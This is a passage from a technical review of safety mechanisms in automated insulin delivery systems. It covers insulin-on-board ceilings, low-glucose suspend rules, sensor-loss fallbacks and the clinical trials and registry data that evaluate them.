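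2. It calculates the excess over the ceiling, then adds 10 minutes' worth of the excess's current rate of change. The result can turn positive before insulin on board reaches the ceiling.
3. If the result is positive, a switch pushes the glucose target upward. Otherwise the switch is off.
4. A filter smooths the on-off signal, so the target moves gradually.
5. The controller calculates its dose from the new target.

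Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL and the target is 100. The controller responds to the gap of 80 by adding insulin. If the safety layer raises the target to 200, the gap becomes −20, and the controller cuts insulin below the basal rate. As insulin on board declines, the target gradually returns to 100 and the controller works normally again.

For some controllers, raising the glucose target is gentler than blocking doses at the output. If a limit keeps cutting a PID controller's doses, the integral term keeps growing and can cause an overdose once the limit lifts. A higher target shrinks the gap between measured and target glucose, which feeds the integral term. Unlike a cut at the output, however, this method works only if the controller responds to its target as expected. That is a safe assumption for an equation with a few gains, but engineers would have to verify it for a neural network.

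Revert Tomás and colleagues tested the layer on ten virtual adults in a simulator that the FDA accepts for preclinical testing. They describe the layer as robust to sensor failures and oversized meal boluses, which makes sense because its limit depends on the insulin record.

In a later trial, 20 adults each ate a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate. According to Bertachi and colleagues, the researchers added the next hour's basal insulin to the usual bolus. They set each person's ceiling at the insulin on board that the model predicted for 90 minutes after this larger bolus. The bolus immediately raised estimated insulin on board above the ceiling, so the safety layer stopped further delivery for about 90 minutes, then let the controller resume. Participants spent less time with high glucose than on their usual therapy, without more hypoglycemia. The result is useful but narrow, because the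 researchers knew the size of the meal in advance and calculated the ceiling for it.

Fushimi, Rosales and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial pancreas clinical trials*, adapted the layer for two situations and tested both versions in simulation. One version uses a constant limit to bring in the closed loop gradually after a meal bolus. The other, for systems without meal boluses, uses a limit that varies over time and keeps the closed loop active as long as it does not exceed conventional therapy by more than a set amount.

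### Ceilings that adapt

A limit on insulin on board that suits a 60-gram lunch is too high for the middle of the night, so Bertachi and colleagues set separate limits for day and night. They start from the insulin that the patient's usual basal rate keeps on board, which in their model is about 2.6 units for a rate of 1 unit per hour. They multiply this by 1.3 during the day and 1.1 at night, which gives limits of 3.3 and 2.8 units. These limits include basal insulin, so the controller can raise insulin on board only about 0.8 units above the basal level during the day and 0.3 at night.

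This ceiling is too low after a meal. When the user announces a meal, the algorithm waits 1.5 minutes per gram of carbohydrate, or 67.5 minutes for a 45-gram breakfast. If glucose is then above 150 mg/dL, the algorithm raises the ceiling to the current insulin on board and keeps it there until glucose falls below 140 mg/dL. The controller can then replace insulin as the body uses it, but can't raise insulin on board above that level.

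*Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* describes a layer that accounts for uncertainty in the estimate of insulin on board. A model calculates a lower bound, a middle value and an upper bound for insulin on board, and the layer uses one of these as the ceiling. The choice depends on glucose, the gap between the patient's response and the controller's prediction, and how both are changing. If there are signs that glucose will soon be low, the layer uses the lower bound. It removes the ceiling if glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL and rising at an increasing rate, and the prediction gap is also growing.

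Both studies compared an adaptive ceiling with a single ceiling rule and with no ceiling, using virtual adults.

| Study | Ceiling | Time above 180 mg/dL | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertachi and colleagues, daytime | None | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| | Fixed | 7.3% | 0% |
| | Adaptive | 7.9% | 0% |
| *Interval Safety Layer* | None | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| | One bound throughout | 32.5% | 5.8% |
| | Adaptive | 6.3% | 0% |

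In Bertachi and colleagues' 14-day simulation, nearly all the benefit came from having any ceiling, fixed or adaptive. Across the whole group, there were 112 daytime lows without a ceiling, 4 with a fixed ceiling and 3 with an adaptive one. At night, there were 4 lows with the fixed ceiling and none with the adaptive one. The 3 daytime lows with the adaptive ceiling all resulted from the meal bolus, which the ceiling does not restrict. However, median daytime glucose was 140 mg/dL, compared with 117 without a ceiling.

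The 112 lows probably make the ceiling look more valuable than it is. The researchers used the same controller in every arm, with a target of 100 mg/dL, and an engineer working without a ceiling would presumably choose a gentler controller. But this also suggests that a ceiling is useful for making a more aggressive controller tolerable.

The interval study makes adaptation look far more valuable, mainly because the fixed ceiling it used for comparison performed so badly. With that ceiling, virtual patients spent almost a third of the time above 180 mg/dL and still had lows. The apparent benefit of adapting a ceiling therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers chose the fixed one. The test was also short (36 simulated hours) and fairly favorable to the design, because the researchers assumed a typical variation of 30% within a patient when they built the layer, then varied the virtual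 patients' physiology by the same 30%, though in other parameters.

The same study found that the layer seemed "to almost override the controller during the night". The researchers consider this desirable, since the layer was preventing low blood glucose. But a layer that acts for hours every night is doing part of the controller's normal job, so engineers have to judge it on how well it doses as well as on whether it can stop a rare bad dose.

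A third design, HypoSafe, described in *Integration of a safety module to prevent rebound hypoglycemia in closed loop*, is meant to prevent rebound lows. These can occur when the user eats after a low and the algorithm responds to the rising glucose with insulin that causes another low. HypoSafe limits the dose according to the current glucose level and the lowest reading of the past hour. In 100 virtual adults who ate three unannounced meals, rebound lows fell from 39 to 0. When the researchers caused a low with an oversized manual bolus, rebound lows fell from 55 to 7.

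### Caps in commercial and open-source systems

Commercial products mostly use simpler caps. Pumps have a maximum basal rate, which the user or clinic sets. Tandem's Control-IQ, which grew out of research at the University of Virginia, gives at most one automatic correction bolus an hour and delivers 60% of the calculated amount. This limit closely resembles the cautious controller in the hospital studies. Medtronic's 780G is less restrictive and can give a correction every five minutes.

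Some systems also limit how long the algorithm can stay at an extreme. The MiniMed 670G leaves automatic mode after four hours at maximum delivery or two and a half hours at minimum delivery. Many hours at the maximum with no fall in glucose may mean the cannula has come loose or the sensor is wrong, and more insulin from the algorithm would solve neither problem. But a patient with an infection may need the maximum for that long, and then the limit stops the automation when it is most useful. The 780G allows seven hours at the maximum.

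OpenAPS, an open-source algorithm that people with diabetes developed, lets the user set a maximum for insulin on board, in units. In recent versions, this maximum covers insulin from all sources, so a large manual bolus can use up the whole allowance and prevent the algorithm from adding more. The user can still take another bolus. When the maximum is zero, the algorithm can reduce insulin but can't build up any extra. New users of AndroidAPS, a smartphone app that runs OpenAPS, have traditionally started with this setting.

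OpenAPS also caps the basal rate, by default at three times the highest rate in the user's daily schedule or four times the currently scheduled rate, whichever is lower. The pump's own maximum also applies. The algorithm can give "supermicroboluses", small boluses that it combines with a cut in basal insulin so that the insulin acts sooner. By default, each is at most 30 minutes' worth of basal insulin. Temporary basal commands expire if the algorithm doesn't renew them.

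Users can change most of these settings, so they can weaken the safety layer by entering a larger number, although AndroidAPS has built-in upper limits for each age group. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, say that OpenAPS has more adjustable parameters than any other system and that, ideally, someone with expertise in both diabetes and the algorithm would tune them. Few people have both. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* notes that users have to build and set up the system themselves and that no authority regulates it.

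### The CREATE trial

Before 2022, the evidence for open-source systems came mostly from small observational studies. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports the first large randomized trial, CREATE. The trial assigned 44 people to a modified version of AndroidAPS with the OpenAPS algorithm and 53 to an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. About half of the participants were children aged 7 to 15. Lewis is a founder of OpenAPS.

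Over 24 weeks, time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the automated group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), and age made no clear difference. According to Healio's *DIY artificial pancreas increases time in range vs. pump therapy* (2022), 60% of the automated group and 15% of the control group met the goal of spending more than 70% of the time in range. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. Two people left the automated group because of connection problems.

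In a 24-week continuation, the control group switched to the open-source system too, and most participants used a different pump from the one in the first phase. Over the whole study, time in range was 12.2 percentage points higher with automation (10.4 to 14.1), again without any severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. Six people withdrew, three of them because of the hardware.

These results are good and comparable to those of commercial systems. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, reach a similar view of a separate crossover trial of AndroidAPS in 20 people, which raised no safety concerns over four weeks. De Bock also worked on CREATE. Still, CREATE covers only about 60 patient-years of automated dosing, so the true rate of severe hypoglycemia could be as high as 5 per 100 patient-years. Its participants also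 had a trial team's support, so the results are weaker evidence about someone who sets up the system alone and chooses a high ceiling.

### How high to set the ceiling

The right limit depends on how much of the dosing the algorithm has to do. If the user doses for meals, the limit can be low because the algorithm only has to make corrections. Some OpenAPS users no longer announce meals. In CLOSE-IT, a randomized trial of this approach that Lal and colleagues describe, adults who stopped announcing meals spent 66% of the time in range after 12 weeks, compared with 69% for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 points, small enough for the approach to count as non-inferior. But an algorithm that has to cover a whole dinner must be allowed to put a dinner's worth of insulin on board, and it could then deliver up to that much in response to a false rise in sensor readings at three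 in the morning.

An adaptive ceiling could be high at dinner and low at night only if the system can distinguish the two situations. Bertachi and colleagues' design relies on the user to announce the meal, and they warn that it may fail to prevent high glucose when a patient forgets to do so. The interval design relies on glucose trends and the controller's prediction errors, so a sensor error can raise both the ceiling and the dose the controller calculates at the same time.

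To verify an adaptive ceiling, an engineer has to work out how much insulin it would allow if every input were wrong. Bertachi and colleagues' rule is fairly reassuring because, once the post-meal check is due, the ceiling can rise no higher than the insulin already on board or the normal daytime limit, whichever is greater. HypoSafe can only lower a dose, so at worst it leaves the original controller's dose unchanged or withholds insulin for too long. The interval design can remove its ceiling completely, and its safety then depends on the controller it was meant to restrain. A fixed maximum above the adaptive ceiling would still limit the dose in that case, much as AndroidAPS's age limits restrict the settings users can choose, but someone would have to decide how high to set that maximum.

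## Rules that stop insulin when glucose is low or falling

A ceiling on insulin on board limits how much insulin can build up, but it normally still allows basal insulin, and even that can be too much after a day of hard exercise. A suspend rule handles this by stopping the pump completely when the sensor shows that glucose is low or the trend suggests it soon will be. Manufacturers built such rules into pumps before they sold pumps that calculate their own doses. Medtronic's Paradigm Veo has had one outside the United States since 2009. Researchers could therefore test suspend rules on pumps that otherwise followed a programmed schedule.

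### Stopping at a threshold and stopping on a trend

In threshold suspension, the pump sounds an alarm when a sensor glucose reading falls to a fixed level, such as 70 mg/dL. If the user ignores the alarm, the pump stops basal insulin for up to two hours, then returns to the programmed rate.

Predictive suspension extrapolates the recent trend and stops insulin before glucose reaches the threshold. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of the danger in children and adolescents, gives the stopping rule for one such pump, Medtronic's MiniMed 640G. Together with the pump's conditions for restarting, it works like this:

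1. The pump stops if glucose is no more than 70 mg/dL above the user's low limit and the prediction for 30 minutes ahead is no more than 20 mg/dL above it.
2. After at least 30 minutes, the pump restarts if glucose is at least 20 mg/dL above the limit and heading for more than 40 mg/dL above it in the next half hour.
3. After two hours, the pump restarts in any case.

If the low limit is 70 mg/dL, the pump stops insulin when glucose is at or below 140 and predicted to be 90 or less. It restarts early when glucose is at least 90 and predicted to be more than 110. The table shows a hypothetical night with a basal rate of 1 unit per hour. For simplicity, each prediction extends the change over the last 15 minutes in a straight line. Medtronic's method may well be more complex.

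| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Prediction for 30 minutes later | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | 150 | – | On |
| 1:15 | 138 | 114 | On |
| 1:30 | 124 | 96 | On |
| 1:45 | 110 | 82 | Stops |
| 2:00 | 98 | 74 | Off |
| 2:15 | 88 | 68 | Off |
| 2:30 | 81 | 67 | Off |
| 2:45 | 78 | 72 | Off |
| 3:00 | 80 | 84 | Off |
| 3:15 | 86 | 98 | Off |
| 3:30 | 95 | 113 | Restarts |

The pump is off for 105 minutes and withholds 1.75 units of insulin, and glucose never falls below 78 mg/dL. If the pump had kept running, glucose might have reached 70 at about 2:45. A threshold rule would have stopped the pump only then, an hour later than the predictive rule and after another unit of insulin. If one unit lowers this user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the extra insulin could leave it up to that much lower over the following hours. But a predictive rule also stops insulin on nights when glucose would have leveled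 off at 85 anyway.

### ASPIRE In-Home

*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) describes ASPIRE In-Home, the main trial of threshold suspension. Participants were aged 16 to 70 and had at least two lows at night during a two-week run-in period. For three months, 121 of them used the Veo with its threshold initially set at 70 mg/dL, and 126 used a similar Medtronic pump without the rule. Both groups wore the same kind of glucose sensor. The Veo group had to keep the rule on from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. and could choose whether to use it during the day.

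Lows at night fell from 2.2 to 1.5 per person per week, or by 31.8%, with the rule. The primary measure combined how far glucose fell below 65 mg/dL with how long it stayed there, and by this measure the average low was 37.5% smaller. That is roughly the difference between an hour and a half at 49 mg/dL and an hour there. Because lows were both rarer and milder, the total burden fell by about 57%. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 6.0% of the night with the rule and 10.0% without it, a difference of 24 minutes in a ten-hour night.

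Average glucose hardly changed. The two groups' changes in HbA1c differed by 0.05 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.15), well inside the margin of 0.4 the investigators had set in advance. Nobody in either group had ketoacidosis.

All four severe lows in the trial occurred in the control group, which would happen about one time in 15 even if the rule had no effect on severe lows. The details of the episodes also make it harder to credit the rule. Only one clearly began within the hours when the rule was compulsory. In another, the sensor never read below 76 mg/dL, so a threshold of 70 would not have stopped the pump.

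Medtronic funded the trial and took part in the analysis, and participants knew which pump they had. The primary measure excluded any low during which the user had operated the pump, so it mainly counted lows that people slept through or ignored, which are the ones an automatic rule should help most.

### PROLOG and other trials of predictive rules

Tandem sold a predictive rule called Basal-IQ before it introduced Control-IQ. The rule fits a line to the last four sensor readings and stops insulin if the line falls below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes, or if glucose is already below 70. It restarts insulin as soon as glucose begins to rise, so its suspensions tend to be short.

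Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this rule in the PROLOG trial (*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia*). The 103 participants, aged 6 to 72, spent three weeks with the rule and three weeks with an ordinary pump and sensor, in random order. Median time below 70 mg/dL was 2.6% with the rule and 3.2% without it, compared with 3.6% before the trial. Mean glucose was 159 mg/dL in both periods, although the rule stopped insulin for an average of 104 minutes a day. The only severe low occurred without the rule.

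The absolute benefit was about ten minutes a day, much less than in ASPIRE In-Home. But ASPIRE In-Home selected people with frequent lows at night, who had more to gain, so the smaller benefit doesn't mean that predictive suspension works less well than threshold suspension.

An earlier predictive algorithm ran on a laptop beside the bed. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, a review, describes its 42-night randomized trials in 127 people aged 4 and over. Among the older adolescents and adults, glucose fell below 60 mg/dL on 21% of nights with the algorithm and 33% of nights without it. But their morning glucose was above 180 mg/dL more often, after 27% of nights with the algorithm and 21% without it. Among 11- to 14-year-olds, morning glucose was above 180 mg/dL after 42% of nights with the algorithm and 32% without it. Morning ketones did not rise significantly.

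*Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a 2023 systematic review, found 11 studies of threshold and predictive suspension, with 1,130 participants in all. Ten of the studies were randomized. Manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave in-kind support to three more.

### Why this is the cleanest evidence for a fixed layer

In these trials the pump's basal schedule did not adapt, so an adaptive dosing algorithm cannot explain the result. In PROLOG, the same people used a pump with and without the rule. In ASPIRE In-Home, the two groups took similar amounts of insulin and did similar numbers of finger-stick tests and sensor calibrations, so Bergenstal and colleagues attributed the reduction in hypoglycemia to the rule itself, which seems right. No trial of a complete closed-loop system supports such a direct inference about its safety layer.

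The size of the effect may not carry over to an adaptive controller, though. A good controller already cuts insulin as glucose falls, so a suspend rule has fewer lows left to prevent, and those may be the hardest to prevent. When glucose rises after a suspension, a controller may also add extra insulin and cause another low, whereas a programmed pump resumes its schedule.

*Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* (Bally, Thabit and colleagues, 2017) sets out a Cambridge team's protocol for a trial in which 84 people would use either a closed loop with threshold suspension or an ordinary pump and sensor with neither. The trial could show whether the combination worked, but it would have needed a third group using the closed loop alone to show what the suspend rule added.

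The protocol gives a good reason for keeping the rule separate from the controller. In the group's earlier systems, the pump returned to its programmed basal rate if it lost contact with the device running the algorithm. A lost connection could therefore end a suspension started by the algorithm while glucose was still low. This may have happened in the two severe lows that followed a lost wireless link in the Cambridge overnight trials. In the newer design, the suspend rule runs inside the pump, which receives the sensor's readings directly, so the rule still works when the phone running the algorithm is out of range.

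### Late and false suspensions

Insulin that the pump has already delivered keeps acting after a suspend rule stops the pump, so glucose can stay low even when the pump stops on time. In ASPIRE In-Home, 1,438 nighttime suspensions lasted the full two hours and had enough sensor data to analyze. Glucose was still below 70 mg/dL at the end of 33.1% of them.

The same delay affects the recovery. Average glucose was 93 mg/dL when the pump restarted and 169 mg/dL two hours later, when 26.0% of readings were above 200 mg/dL. The earlier insulin has mostly faded by the restart and new basal insulin acts slowly, so the user has little active insulin for a while. Food may also have caused some of the rise; the investigators did not know whether participants had eaten.

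Most suspensions were much shorter. At night, the median was 12 minutes, and 43.1% lasted less than five. Over the full 24 hours, the median was under a minute and a half. Presumably the alarm often prompted the user to step in, or glucose was only briefly at the threshold. The trial therefore tested the rule together with its alarm and a user who could respond to it. People use these pumps that way, but the result is a poor guide to what the rule would achieve if users never woke to the alarm.

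A suspend rule can also respond to the falsely low readings that occur when someone sleeps on the sensor. Bequette and colleagues describe an algorithm that identifies this fault by an initial fall faster than the body could produce. It detected 88% of such episodes over 1,125 nights at home. But a suspend rule that ignores suspicious falls might also ignore a real one, which on a single night is usually a worse mistake than stopping insulin unnecessarily for an hour.

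### Why the pump has to restart

Suspending insulin unnecessarily is the milder mistake, but it becomes serious if it continues. In the studies that Klonoff and colleagues pooled, ketones took an average of eight hours to reach a moderately raised level, much longer than a single two-hour suspension. This fits the reassuring ketone results in ASPIRE In-Home. Mean blood ketones were 0.31 mmol/L with the rule and 0.28 mmol/L without it, and 0.2% of morning urine tests in each group showed large amounts of ketones.

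Limiting each suspension to two hours does not limit the total time the pump is off. Suppose a faulty sensor reads 60 mg/dL all night, and the rule allows the pump to stop again after running for half an hour. In ten hours, the pump would be off for eight and would deliver 2 units instead of 10. The user could wake up with high glucose and rising ketones even though each suspension obeyed the rule. A designer also needs a limit on total time off, or an alarm that someone will act on.

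A pump that restarts on a timer will sometimes deliver insulin while glucose is still low. The ASPIRE In-Home results suggest that this is usually tolerable. A third of the two-hour suspensions ended with glucose below 70 mg/dL, but only 3.9% of readings were below 70 two hours later.

How long a pump can safely deliver no insulin depends on how much insulin is still active in the body and how long the pump has already been off. A rule based only on current glucose accounts for neither. This matters when stopping the pump is the fallback for a less predictable controller.

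### Ketoacidosis in the German-led registry

The suspend trials were too small to detect a rise in ketoacidosis. ASPIRE In-Home followed people with the rule for only about 30 patient-years, so even with no cases, the true rate could have been as high as 10 per 100 patient-years. Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger group in *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*. They used a registry of 250 diabetes centers in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Luxembourg to compare 7,088 people aged 2 to 20 on hybrid closed loops with 6,834 on open-loop therapy, meaning a pump and a glucose sensor without automated dosing. The median follow-up was 1.6 years.

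| Events per 100 patient-years | Closed loop | Open loop | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoglycemic coma | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.68 (0.48 to 0.97) |
| Severe hypoglycemia | 5.59 | 6.63 | 0.84 (0.69 to 1.03) |
| Ketoacidosis | 1.74 | 0.96 | 1.81 (1.37 to 2.40) |
| Ketoacidosis, HbA1c of 8.5% or higher | 5.25 | 1.53 | 3.43 (1.69 to 6.97) |

For every 1,000 users, closed-loop therapy was associated with about three fewer comas a year and eight more cases of ketoacidosis. Glucose was in range an average of 64% of the time with the closed loop, compared with 52% without it.

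The registry comparison can't establish that automatic suspension caused the extra ketoacidosis. Some pumps sold for open-loop use, including the 640G, also have suspend rules, so the comparison does not cleanly separate people with and without such a rule. Suspension is still a plausible cause, because a closed loop withholds insulin far more readily than a programmed pump.

Failed infusion sets are a more obvious cause. They caused the only case of ketoacidosis in *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* and four of the 13 cases in the CamAPS FX data. But cannulas also come loose on open-loop pumps, and T1D Exchange notes that ketones develop for the same reasons on automated systems as on other pumps. These failures could therefore explain a difference between two groups of pump users only if automation made them more common or more harmful.

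Automation could well make infusion site failures more harmful. *Real-Time Detection of Infusion Site Failures in a Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* suggests that people who rely on automation may be slower to act when a device stops working. The software can also be slow to respond, because it records insulin as delivered even if it has leaked onto the skin. Its estimate of insulin on board is then too high, and a ceiling may block further doses. A suspend rule could add to the problem indirectly. If the pump has just been suspended for two hours when the cannula fails, the body has less insulin in reserve and ketones should start to rise sooner. Pump logs from the hours before each failure could show how often failures follow a suspension.

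The two groups may also have differed before they got their devices. Karges and colleagues weighted participants so that the groups matched on several recorded characteristics, but a registry is unlikely to capture everything that affects the risk, such as how often a teenager skips insulin. The possible confounders are strong. In *Impact of social vulnerability on glycemic control and diabetes technology use*, a study of young Americans, each additional percentage point of HbA1c was associated with a 30% higher rate of ketoacidosis, and the rate was also higher among Black patients and those on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Closed loops would look more dangerous than they are if clinics gave them to patients who were already struggling, and safer than they are if clinics favored well-organized families.

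The figures for people with an HbA1c of 8.5% or higher are particularly hard to interpret. Closed-loop systems usually lower HbA1c, so people whose HbA1c stays high while using one may often have the automation off or miss meal boluses. They may not be comparable to open-loop users with the same HbA1c.

Randomized trials avoid selection in who gets the device. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* pooled six of them and reports a rate ratio for ketoacidosis of 2.24 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42). That interval is much narrower than eight cases can support. A simple calculation from seven cases against one, in groups of equal size, gives an interval that includes no difference. The pooled result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that selection isn't the whole explanation.

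The opposing evidence is no stronger. In *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology*, Graham, Mueller and colleagues (2024) followed people who started using Control-IQ and found less ketoacidosis and less severe hypoglycemia than in historical data. The study had no comparison group of its own, and several of the researchers worked for Tandem, which makes the system.

Diabetic ketoacidosis has many other causes. *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* covers ten years at a Norwegian university hospital and includes 276 admissions of people already diagnosed with type 1 diabetes. Forgotten or deliberately omitted insulin accounted for 91 admissions, infection for 63 and pump failure for 24. Six admissions involved an automated system, and pump failure caused three of those. The study doesn't give the number of people in the area who used such systems, so its data can't be used to estimate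 their relative risk.

The registry result is probably not just chance, and some real increase in ketoacidosis among closed-loop users is plausible. Slow recognition of failed infusion sets seems more likely to be the main cause than the suspend rule, because trials of the rule found no rise in ketones. But those trials used the rule with programmed pumps, lasted weeks or months, and had study teams supervising the participants.

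A sensor that measures ketones continuously could detect missing insulin whatever the cause. *Continuous ketone monitoring for people with diabetes* gives international recommendations for using these sensors in people at risk of ketoacidosis. In a case described in *Preventing Diabetic Ketoacidosis with Continuous Ketone Monitoring* (2025), a pump cannula came loose and an alarm sounded when the user's ketones passed 1.0 mmol/L. He replaced the cannula and took extra insulin. His ketones still climbed above 3.1 mmol/L before falling, but he had no symptoms and did not need to go to the hospital.

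## What the system does when it loses sensor data

When sensor readings stop, the system usually delivers a steady basal rate until they return. Readings can stop because the radio signal fails, the calibration expires, or a new sensor is warming up. Without them, the suspend rule cannot work and the controller has no measurement of glucose, but the patient still needs insulin. If the pump stopped, ketones would rise within hours. Repeating the last dose could be worse, because the algorithm chose it for one moment and it may have been several times the basal rate, or zero. A steady basal rate does not correct high or low glucose, but for a few hours it is usually close to what the patient needs.

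Designers still have to decide how long to wait, which basal rate to use, how long the fallback may last and what must happen before automation restarts. The table compares four designs, as described in FDA's summary for Omnipod 5, the Cambridge protocol by Bally and colleagues, the OpenAPS reference design, and Medtronic's support page for the MiniMed 670G, *Safe Basal*.

| System | Trigger | Insulin delivery | Time limit | Return to automation |
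|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | 20 minutes without readings, or sensor warm-up | No more than the programmed basal rate | None given | Automatic, on a valid reading |
| Cambridge trial system | Sensor glucose unavailable | Programmed basal rate within 30 minutes | None given | Not specified in the protocol |
| OpenAPS | Missing or conflicting data, or no new command | Programmed basal rate, at the latest when a 30-minute command runs out | None given | Automatic, when usable data allow a new command |
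| MiniMed 670G | More than 5 minutes without readings, or any of several doubts about the data | Constant rate based on past delivery | 90 minutes, then manual mode | Automatic after a brief dropout, otherwise usually a fingerstick or calibration |

Omnipod 5 has the simplest rule for returning to full automation, which resumes after one valid reading without any action by the user. Its 20-minute wait keeps short dropouts from interrupting automation, and the dose limit keeps the wait fairly safe. Even at the maximum rate, a user whose adaptive basal rate is 1 unit per hour would get only 1 unit more than the basal dose in those 20 minutes.

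### Commands that expire

In many systems the algorithm runs on a phone or small computer separate from the pump. If that device's battery dies, it can't send a command to start the fallback, so the designers put a time limit on every command. When the limit expires, the pump returns to a safe rate on its own.

The developers of OpenAPS built their original algorithm around this idea:

1. Every five minutes or so, the software reads the sensor and asks the pump for its recent doses and settings.
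2. If the dose needs to change, the software sets a temporary basal rate for 30 minutes. It chooses a rate that should keep glucose in a safe range if the pump completes the 30 minutes and then resumes its normal schedule, with no further action by anyone.
3. If later readings show that the rate would overcorrect, the software cancels or replaces it.
4. If no further command arrives, the temporary rate runs out and the pump resumes its schedule.

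Suppose the scheduled rate is 1 unit of insulin per hour all day, which makes OpenAPS's default cap 3 units per hour. If the controller fails just after setting the maximum rate, the pump gives 1.5 units in the next half hour, 1 more than usual. If it fails just after setting the rate to zero, the patient misses half a unit. Both errors are small enough for the patient to recover from, and they can't grow.

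Repeated commands are also harmless in this design. Sending the same temporary rate ten times only extends it slightly, whereas ten identical boluses would deliver ten times the dose. Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often one can be given, so the developers did not let the original algorithm give boluses.

The later version gives small boluses, which cannot expire, so it prepares for a failure before giving each one. The software sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to bring glucose back to a safe range even if the patient's food stops being absorbed, and confirms that the pump is running that rate. It also checks the pump's dose history and how much insulin is in the reservoir. Each bolus is at most a third of the insulin the software calculates the patient needs, so if two controllers dosed at the same moment by mistake, together they would give no more than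 two-thirds.

OpenAPS treats conflicting data much like missing data. If it predicts low glucose but the readings are rising, it cancels any temporary rate and waits for a clearer trend.

Other systems use the same half-hour limit. Loop, another open-source system, issues all its temporary basal rates for 30 minutes, according to LoopKit's *Auto adjust*. The YpsoPump has the same limit when it loses contact with the CamAPS FX app, according to a support document from its brand, mylife Diabetescare. The pump then returns to its programmed rates and shows a warning that the user must confirm.

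Lost connections are common enough that the system's response to them matters. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, connectivity and communication problems made up 27% of the issues users reported, more than any other kind. Among 481 people with six months of data, Loop was adjusting the basal rate for a median of at least 83% of the time. This figure is a minimum because the data did not show what Loop was doing the rest of the time.

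An expiring command can also end a suspension too early. OpenAPS stops insulin while glucose is low by renewing a command that sets the delivery rate to zero, so if the controller fails, delivery resumes within half an hour whether or not glucose has recovered. The Cambridge team solved this problem with a separate suspend rule inside the pump.

### Safe Basal in the MiniMed 670G

The 670G falls back for many more reasons than a lost signal. Its automation is called Auto Mode, and the fallback within it is called Safe Basal. Medtronic lists these triggers:

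- no sensor data for more than five minutes
- a fingerstick result that differs from the sensor reading by 35% or more
- signs that the sensor is reading too low
- reaching the time limit at maximum or minimum delivery

A sensor change also puts the pump into Safe Basal, for up to 90 minutes. In this state, the pump delivers insulin at a constant rate calculated from its record of past delivery and does not respond to sensor readings, even if they are available. After a brief loss of signal, normal operation resumes without user action. After the other triggers, the user must enter a fingerstick result and sometimes calibrate the sensor. If the problem remains after 90 minutes, the pump switches from Auto Mode to Manual Mode. Reaching the time limit at maximum or minimum delivery therefore ends Auto Mode only if the user doesn't respond. But some alarms, including those for prolonged high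 glucose and blocked insulin flow, end Auto Mode directly, according to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*.

Suppose the sensor signal fails at 1 a.m. and comes back at 3. The 670G enters Safe Basal just after 1:05, sounds an alert at 1:30 and switches to Manual Mode at about 2:35. When the signal returns, Omnipod 5 would resume automation by itself, but the 670G's user has to wake up and restart Auto Mode. Medtronic's *Before using Auto Mode* requires a fingerstick result from the past 12 minutes, and a calibration if the sensor needs one. After starting a new sensor, the user has to calibrate it and then wait 30 minutes before entering the fingerstick result.

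Asking for a fingerstick when sensor data returns is reasonable because it checks the sensor against a separate measurement. Omnipod 5 instead relies on the returning sensor data, which could still be wrong. But requiring a fingerstick makes more work for the patient, often at night.

The exit to Manual Mode is also less defensible in another respect, because it does not turn on the pump's suspend rule. Medtronic tells users who want that protection to switch it on in a menu. A pump might spend four hours at maximum delivery, then 90 minutes in Safe Basal while the user sleeps, before it exits to Manual Mode. The last of the large doses would then be near its peak effect. The sensor may be working properly, but the pump would be following a fixed schedule and would not suspend delivery if glucose fell.

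### Exits, and people who gave up

Participants in the 670G's pivotal trials used Auto Mode most of the time. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) gives medians of 80.6% for children, 75.8% for adolescents and 88.0% for adults. Use outside trials was often much lower. Duffus, Al Ta'ani and colleagues (2020) found a median of 38.5% among 96 children and young adults, at least a quarter of whom did not use Auto Mode at all.

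Even among 58 users who did well with the system, with a mean time in range of 73%, the pump left Auto Mode about four times a week. Sensor problems caused 39% of the exits that had a recorded explanation, high glucose caused 23%, and users switched the automation off themselves in 16%.

*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* followed 79 people aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped using Auto Mode, the system's automated insulin delivery, by three months, and 33% had stopped at 12 months. Of those 26 people, 16 blamed sensor issues, three had trouble getting supplies, three feared hypoglycemia, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports.

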